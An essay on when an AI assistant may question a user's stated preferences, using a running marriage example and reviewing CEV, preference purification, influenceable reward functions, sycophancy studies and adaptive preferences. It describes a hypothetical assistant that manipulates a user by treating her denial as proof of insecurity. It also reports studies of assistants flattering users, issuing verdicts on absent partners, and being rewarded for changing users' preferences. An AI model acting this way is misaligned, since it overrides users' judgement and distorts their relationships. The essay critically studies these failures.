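Suppose she hears Promise first and accepts it. When she hears Freedom, she thinks of a husband who promised to love only his wife and now loves someone else as well. Freedom conflicts with Promise in his case, so she adds an exception to Freedom: nobody may tell another adult whom to love, unless that adult has made a promise. She grows up to value exclusivity and thinks Ben is bound by it.

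Suppose instead that she hears Freedom first. She then adds the exception to Promise, so that promises bind people unless they are about whom to love. She grows up to think that no spouse may demand exclusivity.

Both versions of Ana have heard the same arguments, hold consistent principles and believe nothing false. Both sets of values are stable, since hearing either argument again would change nothing. Each Ana already accepts both principles, one with an exception. Ten principles would have 3,628,800 possible orders, though many would presumably lead to the same values.

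A natural reply is that a fully informed Ana would also know that the order of the lectures affects her values. Most people would dislike learning this about themselves, so she would keep thinking until she reached a view that didn't depend on the order.

This would often work. She could compare the two principles side by side and ask which one deserves the exception. If something else she cares about favours Promise, such as how much she relied on her parents' word as a child, both versions of Ana could find it, and the order would no longer matter. But if nothing else she cares about favours either principle, she would know that her view was an accident and have no better view to replace it. She might not mind. If she met Ben only because she missed a train, remembering that won't make her love him less. And if she does look for a rule to break the tie, her choice may depend on which rule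 she considers first.

CEV could deal with this by predicting where every order would lead and acting only on what the results have in common. It would treat the differences as spread and leave those questions open. Arbital proposes something similar for a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could ask what he would want us to do if he understood that his preferences are circular. If his answer varied wildly with how someone explained the problem, we should do something simpler, such as letting him pick his own toppings. This approach is safe enough, but it gives CEV less to act on the more people's values depend on order. For example, nearly every order may lead Ana to oppose cruelty, while the orders split evenly on marriage.

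### Why should Ana listen to a wiser Ana?

Philosophers discussed a similar idea before anyone applied it to AI. According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for Ana is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. David Sobel and Connie Rosati published influential criticisms of these theories in the 1990s, and their criticisms apply to CEV too.

Sobel doubted that one person could have all the relevant knowledge at once. To compare an exclusive marriage with an open one, the adviser would have to know how it feels to live fifty years of each. Reading about them isn't enough, since part of what Ana values is how it feels to have had only one love. If the adviser lives the exclusive life first and remembers it, she can't then experience the open one as somebody who has never known anything else. If she forgets the first life before starting the second, she must somehow recover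 both sets of memories at the end and compare them fairly. The life she recovers last may colour her view of the other, so the problem of order arises for lives as it does for arguments.

A reader's comment on Arbital takes up another of Sobel's objections. An adviser with perfect abilities might see Ana's ordinary life as we might see a life after severe brain damage, and decide she would be better off dead. The reader suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills Ana could gain herself with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see Ana as misinformed rather than hopeless. This seems to remove the worst version of the problem, but it doesn't help with comparing the marriages, because no amount of time would let Ana live both from the start.

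Rosati doubted that a fully informed Ana would have authority over the real one. Learning everything would change Ana's personality as well as her beliefs, and the real Ana might not share the new woman's tastes and loyalties. It's then unclear why she should care what this woman wants for her. Ana has an obvious reason to listen to an adviser who only knows which box the diamond is in, because she wants the diamond. But if the adviser has become bored with marriage after living a thousand lives, Ana can reasonably say that the boredom is the adviser's own business. Yudkowsky's measure of distance addresses part of this worry, since a very distant self has little power to require anything. But that self can still veto things, and Ana might not want a stranger to have that power either.

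The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the criticism further in *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. There are many ways to idealise a person, they may lead to different values, and the facts about the person as she is may not determine which is correct. He concludes that we can choose how much authority to give the results of such a process, but shouldn't expect it to reveal values that were there all along. Yudkowsky had already noticed the difficulty in the 2004 paper. He writes that different starting definitions of volition might settle into different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and that he can accept this as long as the result is a nice place to live. That's fair if all the endpoints are nice, but Ana and Ben disagree about which kinds of marriage are nice.

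### How much agreement should we expect?

Whether people would converge is partly an empirical question, and nobody has been able to test it. In a later essay, Carlsmith calls strong convergence a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that people would converge, and instead assume that disagreement will last.

Carlsmith bases his doubt partly on an argument that people in AI safety often make about machines. They expect an AI's goals to begin as a tangle, so that its final goals depend on small details of how it resolves the conflicts among them. Nothing corrects those goals the way facts about the world can correct its predictions. Carlsmith points out that human minds are a tangle too. People share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, but nobody has shown that this is enough to lead them to the same values.

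Carlsmith also borrows an image from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split. Nearly all of them imply that it's wrong to steal from the poor, but their implications differ greatly in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, are alike in most other ways. Yet Carlsmith suggests that if each had unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

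This is mainly a worry about what people would do with enormous power, and Carlsmith himself thinks many humans would use it far better than an AI that only wanted paperclips. Marriage is different, because Ana and Ben disagree about an ordinary Thursday evening. His observation that much of what people want is for themselves and those close to them matters more here, since two such people can agree on every fact and still want incompatible things. Ana wants to be the only person Ben loves, and an equally well-informed rival may want to be that person instead.

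Wei Dai, in *Morality Is Scary* (2021), doubts that most people want what extrapolation offers. He thinks many AI researchers picture people as confused about morality and eager to work out what they value through careful thought. He believes this is true of moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but that most people's morality owes much more to competition for status. If he's right, including people's wish to be better in the extrapolation could make their disagreements worse. Carl may wish he were more like the man his congregation admires most, who hasn't spoken to his own divorced daughter for ten years. Extrapolating Carl together with the rest of his congregation might make them all more like that man. If Carl understood his own motives, he might no longer want to be like him, but he might also be proud to want what good people admire.

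Better-informed people might still agree on simpler things. Most would probably not want to starve or be lied to, and an AI that acted only on such wishes could do a great deal of good.

Yudkowsky never meant people to treat each other this way. He thinks we shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because we are too bad at predicting our friends' wishes and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should respect his choice. An assistant held to the same standard could tell Ana that Ben's friend is his cousin before it wrote her letter, but it couldn't instead write the letter that a wiser Ana might have asked for.

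## What goes wrong when a system treats every preference as an error?

If an assistant wrote the letter a wiser Ana might have asked for, it would be treating her actual request as a mistake, and it could treat everything else she wants the same way. There is a serious argument for correcting people often, though it sounds presumptuous, because many of them want terrible things.

### The case for correction

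Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in "Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws" that engineers shouldn't align AI with people's combined preferences. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly takes physical punishment. Well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. An AI that reflected local opinion might recommend hitting children in one place and describe gay couples as ill in another.

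Kazeev and Phan also think that people's ratings misrepresent what they hope for. People say they want an accurate and honest AI, but when they compare answers they tend to reward the one that agrees with them. A system that ignores some of what they reward may therefore come closer to what they hope for.

The paper proposes a fixed "floor" in place of preferences. The system should maximise competence, which means solving the person's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. An auditor could check each part against something other than opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. Because honesty is a constraint, the system may not give it up for a better result. A system graded only on results would learn to lie to people for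 their own good, since patients, for example, are more likely to take a treatment if someone overstates its benefits.

Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan leave a lot to local variation. They say an assistant should adapt to people's language, holidays and eating habits, and should adapt its advice where no outside benchmark favours one side, as between individualist and collectivist ways of life. They call career advice incompetent if it assumes that a collectivist user thinks like an individualist.

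Ana's wish for exclusivity seems to belong above the floor. Kazeev and Phan concede that no external benchmark exists for values such as gender roles, and it's hard to see what one for exclusivity would be. By their own test, an assistant may correct Ana's beliefs about how long open marriages last but should not try to correct her wish for exclusivity.

The test is less clear in practice. They also hold that questions about relationships have better and worse answers, which show up in people's later psychological health and relationships. If a designer scored advice by whether couples stopped quarrelling, talking Ana out of exclusivity might score very well. Kazeev and Phan would let the user's own goal decide which results count, but Ana and Ben have different goals.

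The floor also excludes less than the paper's examples suggest. Accuracy rules out the claim that homosexuality is a disease, but not the view that two men shouldn't marry, which some people would hold without any false belief. Nor does requiring lawfulness exclude that view in the 67 countries that criminalise gay sex. A designer who wants to exclude it needs a moral judgement that the floor doesn't contain. That judgement may well be right, but no auditor could check it in the way the paper promises.

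### A diagnosis of insecurity

Suppose an assistant corrects people without these limits. Ana asks it to help her write to Ben about his friend, and it asks what she fears would happen if Ben loved someone else. She says that fear has little to do with it, because she would want an exclusive marriage even if she knew he would never leave. The assistant replies that people who feel secure rarely need to control whom their partner sees, so what she calls a commitment is really insecurity. Ana says she isn't insecure. The assistant answers that insecurity is hard to see from the inside, and that her sharp tone suggests the remark touched a nerve. It offers her a different letter, apologising to Ben for her jealousy and promising to work on it. After another half hour, she thanks the assistant and sends the letter.

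The assistant claimed that insecurity produces Ana's wish and that she would lose it if she felt safe. Ana had just said the opposite, and although she could be wrong about herself, the assistant gave no evidence that she was. She may be insecure, and insecurity makes some people possessive, but this shows only that insecurity can produce a wish like hers.

Some invented numbers show how little her wish reveals. Say that 30 per cent of people in Ana's position are insecure, that 90 per cent of the insecure ones want exclusivity, and that 80 per cent of the others want it too. Among those who want exclusivity, the proportion who are insecure is

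$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.33$$

Her wish has raised the probability from 30 to 33 per cent. Watching her for longer won't necessarily help, because a bias can produce the same behaviour as a value.

The assistant then made things worse by counting her denial as a symptom. If she had agreed that she was insecure, it would presumably have taken that as confirmation too. It can't consistently do both. If $I$ means that Ana is insecure and $D$ that she denies it, then

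$$P(I) = P(I \mid D)\,P(D) + P(I \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)$$

The assistant's probability before she answers is an average of its probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, so the two answers can't both raise it. If the assistant starts at 40 per cent, thinks she is equally likely to admit or deny it, and would go up to 70 per cent on an admission, it has to go down to 10 per cent on a denial. If it decides that her answer carries no information, it should stay at 40 per cent whatever she says.

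Therapists who conclude that a client is denying something are sometimes right, but they need evidence beyond the denial itself, such as Ana going through Ben's phone every night. The assistant could have guarded against error by deciding in advance what would count against its diagnosis. Ana's statement that she would want exclusivity in a safe marriage was an obvious candidate, and she had made it before the assistant gave its diagnosis.

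### Is there a rational Ana underneath?

The assistant might say that it was speaking for the real Ana, whose judgement her fears had distorted. Economists who study irrational choices often reason similarly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe how these economists treat choices that break the rules of rational choice as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen had she not made them, and use that "purified" preference to judge what is good for her. Infante and colleagues argue that this method assumes a rational agent inside every person, trapped in a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

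In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Having owned a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They then imagine Joe, who picks cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. Economists who want to help Joe assume that SuperReasoner would choose the same food wherever it was placed. But SuperReasoner might know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake and still be unable to determine which is worth more to him. He would still feel Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front, and following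 it would break no rule of reasoning. So even if we removed all of Joe's errors, we might not find a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

Some economists identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind rather than the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective part evolved later and seems mainly to help the automatic part with difficult problems. We have no reason to expect the reflective part to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

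Reflection can also give a person a new preference instead of revealing one they already had. The decision theorist Leonard Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own theory. He redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, changed his second preference, and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think his reasoning led to the only correct answer. Ana's long conversation with the assistant may likewise have led her to a view she can accept, without revealing what she wanted before.

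Some corrections are acceptable. When energy suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has almost certainly made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of anyone's feelings.

A defender of purification could say that correction doesn't require an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, knows that eating a whole box of chocolates is bad for it and regrets it every time, her own attitudes are enough for us to call it a mistake. This seems right, and it limits what Infante and colleagues have shown. Their argument is strongest against economists who claim to have found a complete hidden ranking of preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom they criticise, doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

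Unlike the woman with the chocolates, Ana doesn't regret wanting exclusivity. The assistant introduced the conflict itself, since nothing else she told it conflicts with that preference.

Infante and colleagues also don't object to adjusting someone's inconsistent preferences to fit a model, provided nobody claims that the person held the adjusted preferences all along. An assistant could do this openly by telling Ana that, to plan the month, it will assume she minds dinners and doesn't mind dancing. She could then tell it to assume something else.

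### A system that gains by changing people

Training may also bias the assistant toward its diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis is true. If training rewards the assistant for satisfying Ana, it can do so by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want something easier to provide.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when the second option pays. Most methods at the time assumed that a person's preferences stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues let them change, partly in response to what the system does, and asked which version of the person should judge the result. One option is to let her judge each step as she is at that moment:

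$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind at step $t$, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The function $R_{\theta_t}$ gives the rating she would, in that state of mind, assign to the system's action $a_t$, which takes the world from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$.

In their example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates every later one +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it keeps growing. So over any period longer than two steps, the system gets the highest total by converting him, even though he would have objected at the start.

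An assistant rewarded each week for Ana's contentment would face a similar trade-off. Telling her that she is insecure might lower its reward for a week, then raise it for years because she no longer minds Ben's Thursdays. The assistant could learn to do this without anyone programming it to favour open marriages. If Ben were easier to change, it would try to change him instead.

Judging every step by the person's original preferences removes the reward for converting him. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues warn that a therapy chatbot could likewise reinforce unhealthy habits of thought that its user would otherwise have come to question. They compared eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts, and each either rewarded influence that people might not want or made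 the system so cautious that it could often do nothing.

The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. If the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and a child who hated the first lesson but later loved them, many people would want the system to go ahead.

These results describe incentives in small invented examples. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have an objective close to the one in the formula, and so have an incentive to change their users. This argument doesn't establish whether a particular system has learned to do so.

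Kanwal and Tran (2026) later broadened the idea in *Constructive Alignment*. They describe preferences as layers, from passing wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values, and argue that people form all of them partly by interacting with the world. Even asking about a preference can change it, as when people like a medical treatment better after hearing how many patients survive than after hearing how many die. If so, an assistant can't ask Ana about her marriage without influencing her to some degree. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how AI systems change people over time, so that the changes don't result from manipulation and people endorse them on reflection.

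This proposal is theoretical, and endorsement is a weak test if the system can influence endorsement too. After her conversation, Ana might sincerely endorse having become less jealous. Kanwal and Tran also give a good reason not to accept every preference as it stands. Feminist scholars have argued that unequal power shapes what women want, including how far they obey other people. It may have helped shape Ana's view of marriage, but also her readiness to apologise to Ben.

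### Whose idea of a healthy marriage?

When the assistant calls Ana insecure, it relies on some idea of how a secure person loves. No benchmark provides that idea, so it must come from the developer's instructions, the raters' choices or the text the model learned from. The assistant then describes Ana's departure from that idea as a psychological problem, which sounds less like an opinion than telling her she is wrong about marriage would.

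A system with different values could easily treat Ben's preference as the error instead. Kazeev and Phan think engineers can already train an AI to share the values of a Silicon Valley optimist or a devout religious traditionalist. The traditionalist's assistant might leave Ana alone and ask Ben what he is running away from, and it could conclude that he was afraid of commitment whatever he answered.

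Researchers have good evidence that training data leaves assumptions of this kind in AI systems. Kazeev and Phan cite studies in which word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside many language systems, reproduced gender stereotypes from their training text. They also note that many tests of legal reasoning in language models assume American law. These findings concern associations and defaults, and they don't measure how often an assistant corrects someone's view of marriage, gender or sexuality, or in which direction. We would need those figures to judge how serious the problem is.

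Designers may not notice their own assumptions either. Kazeev and Phan, presumably joking, would let an AI adapt to local date formats but never to imperial units, which they call an offence against science and common sense. Even so, this is a small example of a designer's habit becoming a rule for everyone else.

### Handing over judgement

The case against a hidden rational self is philosophical, and the evidence for an incentive to change people comes from simple models. The evidence that people hand over their own judgement comes from a deployed assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or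 with actions that didn't fit their values. To protect users' privacy, other Claude models read and graded the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the main model's grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgement appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

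In some of the severe cases, people asked again and again whether they were wrong or whether a partner loved them. The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. The users accepted these verdicts and rarely argued. In other conversations, the assistant wrote dozens of romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

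Most of these figures count risks, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, and in about 18 of every 100,000 conversations, people appeared to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in which someone had clearly adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own, but they could detect one only if the person said so in the same conversation. Ana, who thanked the assistant and sent the letter, would not have appeared in that count.

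The study doesn't show that assistants habitually treat people's values as errors. The moral verdicts were most often about someone else in the user's life, so a real assistant may be more likely to call Ben manipulative than to call Ana insecure. Assistants most often encouraged false beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, which is nearly the opposite failure. In some of those conversations, users came to believe in plots against them and treated every event as confirmation, much as Ana's assistant did with her answers.

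The grading also depends on Sharma and colleagues' view that people have to discover their values for themselves. An assistant gets the best grade when it helps someone clarify her own view and a worse one when it regularly tells her what is right. Someone who has always taken such questions to a priest or a grandmother might think a clear answer was exactly what she needed. The researchers grant that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and they can't tell from their figures which people were glad to defer and which lost something by it.

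People seem to like these conversations, at least at the time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The rate was well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, probably because many of them had already said they regretted it.

An assistant trained directly on such ratings could learn to encourage people to hand over their judgement. If Ana gave her conversation a thumbs up that evening and regretted the letter a month later, the engineers would probably see only the thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard reward model, trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, would also favour answers that took over the user's judgement. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to do this, generated 32 answers to each, and had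 the reward model choose among them. The answers it chose took over about as often as answers picked at random, so the model did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

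## When may a system question what someone says they want?

An assistant could avoid calling Ana insecure by never questioning her. It would agree when she said that Ben was being selfish, and if she asked for a letter telling him so, it would write one. Although this looks respectful and Ana would probably enjoy it, an assistant that agrees with everyone also affects how people treat each other, and researchers have begun to measure the effect.

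### What agreement does to a quarrel

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 language models for it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). One of their datasets came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all 2,000 posters in the sample to be in the wrong, but on average the models approved of the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases.

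The approval often doesn't sound like flattery. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side then rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or repair things. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for being right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for willingness to repair. When participants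 wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after seeing a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one. Participants still trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

These are large effects for a single conversation, but the comparison chatbot disapproved of what participants had done, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. No one established who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts either, and a person who was in the right may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. If that's common, an assistant that writes Ana's letter without comment may still seem to be telling her she is right.

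Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, whose replies had the approving phrases removed. In one study, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict, and those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less well, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that agreement alone may have less effect than the comparison with a critic implied, though it doesn't contradict the earlier result, because blaming someone else is different from thinking oneself in the right. At the end of a three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

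Warning people about sycophancy doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it didn't reliably weaken their belief that they were right, and it didn't make them more willing to repair the conflict. Because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, the study can't confirm the original effect of sycophancy on these judgments.

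Friends flatter each other too. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng objects that strangers' verdicts may be a poor guide to how people behave in real relationships. Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the AI's role, and that many users expect a neutral outside opinion. An assistant that both Ana and Ben consult has a stronger reason to be impartial, since it can't take each one's side against the other.

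### One marriage, two accounts

When Ana asks for advice, the assistant hears about Ben only from her. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) identified about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that the absent person was in the wrong. People also argued back more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did.

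Anthropic used these patterns to write practice conversations for training later models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The company can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Another Claude model did the grading, though staff checked some of its grades by hand.

A model can also go wrong without taking sides, by sounding sure of what happened. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and Ling (2026) gave models from three companies accounts of ambiguous social situations, and only 9 of the 72 replies left the ambiguity unresolved. The models agreed more often with first-person accounts than with third-person accounts of comparable situations. The sample is small, but the results fit what Anthropic found.

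In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 Reddit conflicts, wrote to four chatbots about each one, once as each party, and counted how often a chatbot told both that they weren't at fault. DeepSeek did so in 82 per cent of conflicts through the interface that programmers use, but in 43 per cent through its consumer app. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app. So a developer could find a model fairly even-handed when testing it through the programmers' interface, then release an app that tells both parties they're not at fault much more often.

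Klem and Peters treat finding both parties "not at fault" as inconsistent, which makes sense for conflicts in which readers had blamed one party. But it might be the right answer to Ana and Ben, since she can want an exclusive marriage and he can ask for a different one without either doing anything wrong. A better test in their case is whether the assistant tells Ana things about Ben that it would take back after hearing from him. It can tell her that her wish is reasonable, but it can't know from her account that he is selfish.

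### Wanting what one can get

Sycophancy is easiest to object to when someone is being unfair to another person. But a system that accepts what people say they want can also harm those people, if they have learned to want very little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has formed it to fit the options she has.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thinks people do this without realizing it, because it hurts to keep wanting what they can't have. This differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a monk might, and from learning by experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country should still prefer it when a city flat becomes available, whereas the fox would probably change his mind if he could reach the grapes. Elster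 also argues that a want can't simply be an adjustment to necessity if the person is free to act otherwise.

Ben could say that Ana's wish is adaptive, since nobody in her family would have considered an open marriage. But he is offering her one now, and she still doesn't want it.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband beat her. For years Vasanti thought the beatings were painful but something women had to put up with. Nussbaum concludes that we can't judge whether a society is just by asking people if they are satisfied. She proposes a list of things everyone should be able to do, such as moving about freely and living safe from assault. The list covers what people are able to do, so a woman with all these options may still choose a very traditional marriage.

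In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader agrees that some preferences deserve suspicion but rejects the idea that the people who hold them can't think for themselves. A woman who gives in to her husband may be making a shrewd bargain to keep her home and her children. Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up in better ones. Outsiders often misjudge these things, so Khader wants them to work it out with the person before trying to change anything.

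Suppose Ruth tells the assistant that a wife should obey her husband and that she is happy to. She asks for help planning a week that he will approve of. Her husband keeps her bank card, reads her messages and hasn't let her see her sister for a year. A sycophantic assistant usually sides with the user against someone absent, but agreeing with Ruth would mean siding with her husband. It would also be a mistake to count her readiness to apologise as a good result, though such readiness counted as one in the experiments on sycophancy.

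### Who gets the label?

One objection is that outsiders apply the word "adaptive" to religious and traditional lives they dislike. Hardly anyone applies it to a young lawyer who comes to love working eighty-hour weeks because only that kind of firm paid enough to clear her debts. Uma Narayan's essay *Minds of Their Own* (2002) discusses Muslim women in Delhi who live in seclusion and veil themselves. Many of them complain about some parts of this life and value others, much as other people do with their own lives. Narayan objects to treating these women as either prisoners or dupes.

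Helen's case shows why the objection matters. She says exactly what Ruth says about obedience, but she joined her church at thirty, earns her own salary and still has lunch with friends who have left. The relevant difference between the two women is what would happen to each if she said no. An assistant that treats belief in obedience as a symptom insults Helen, but one that accepts the belief without question may help Ruth's husband control her.

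This answers much of the objection, because the assistant can ask about money, friends and safety without judging a religion. It doesn't answer all of it, because Ruth may still believe in obedience after she gets her bank card back, and Helen's church may put pressure on her that doesn't show up in her salary. But the assistant can object to the behaviour of Ruth's husband without first deciding whether her value is really hers, because keeping a woman from her sister is wrong even if she has come to accept it.

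### Informing, asking, arguing and steering

An assistant can "question" a preference in several ways. It *informs* Ana if it tells her how long open marriages last, and *asks* if it invites her to explain what exclusivity means to her. It *argues* if it openly gives her reasons to change her mind. It *steers* if it tries to change what she wants without relying on her judgment of those reasons, such as by mentioning only the happy couples.

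The boundaries aren't sharp. "How long have you been afraid of losing Ben?" assumes that the person is afraid, and even a fair question can change what someone wants, as Kanwal and Tran point out. A useful check is whether the assistant could tell Ana what it was doing without spoiling the effect. A fact about divorce rates would still inform her if the assistant explained why it brought it up, but a plan to mention only happy couples would stop working once she knew about it.

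### Conditions for questioning

Five conditions seem relevant to whether an assistant may do any of these things. They are a synthesis that no single author proposes, though most of them have a clear origin.

**The preference rests on a false belief that someone can check.** This condition comes from Hume's point about passions that depend on a mistake of fact. Such a mistake is a good reason to inform someone, but requiring one before the assistant may ask a question is too strict. Ana may want something from Ben that conflicts with what she told her sister about love, and the assistant could fairly ask about that even though she has no facts wrong.

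**Ana would want to know, by her own standards.** Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond relies on this condition, and Williams's view of reasons also leads to it. The condition is easy to abuse, because anyone who likes correcting people can imagine that the people they correct would be grateful. If an assistant can't point to something Ana has said she cares about, it should ask her whether she wants the information.

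**The change doesn't depend on framing or order.** This condition combines the problem of order in extrapolation with Tetlock's observation about redescribed trades. Nobody can run Ana's conversation twice, but the assistant can show her both descriptions at once, for example that 60 of 100 couples stayed together and 40 separated. The condition applies only to what the assistant does to her, because few of her values would pass if it applied to everything that ever shaped her.

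**The user can refuse.** *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else defines or enforces on her behalf. It would let users choose between a system that holds them to their own long-term aims and one that simply follows instructions. Refusing also has to be easy and must not make the help worse. If Ana says she doesn't want to discuss her reasons, the assistant should drop the subject and write the letter as well as it would have if she had explained them.

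**The system doesn't gain from changing what the person wants.** This condition follows from Carroll and colleagues' result that a system can raise its own reward by making people easier to satisfy. A system can also gain from leaving people as they are. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the datasets developers use to train models on human preferences reward sycophantic answers. So the condition should apply when the system stays silent as well as when it corrects someone. A commercial assistant can hardly meet it in full, since its developer profits when people come back, but the developer could at least avoid training on how pleased users were with relationship advice.

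The more an assistant tries to change, the more of these conditions it needs to meet. Telling someone a relevant fact needs little justification if she would want to know it. Arguing against a terminal value usually needs an invitation, because there may be no mistake to correct. Covertly steering someone fails the conditions almost by definition, because she can't refuse something she doesn't know is happening.

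### Three cases

Another example is Nora, who lives in England and asks for help saving her marriage. She mentions that there is no point thinking about divorce because her husband would never agree to it. But since 2022, one spouse in England has been able to apply alone, and the other can't stop the divorce just by objecting.

| | Ana wants exclusivity | Nora thinks her husband can block a divorce | Ruth says she values obedience |
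|---|---|---|---|
| False belief someone can check? | Perhaps about how long open marriages last, but not about what she wants | Yes | Perhaps about money, housing or the law |
| Would she want to know? | Probably, if she is worried that Ben will leave | Almost certainly | Unclear until someone asks her safely |
| Independent of framing and order? | Doubtful for arguments about marriage | Yes | Hard to tell while her husband controls whom she hears from |
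| Can she refuse? | Yes | Yes | She can refuse the assistant, but perhaps not her husband |
| Does the system gain? | Yes, if training rewards it for making her content | Very little | Yes, if she comes to rely on it instead of other people |
| What may the assistant do? | Inform and ask, and argue if she invites it | Inform | Ask about safety and inform |

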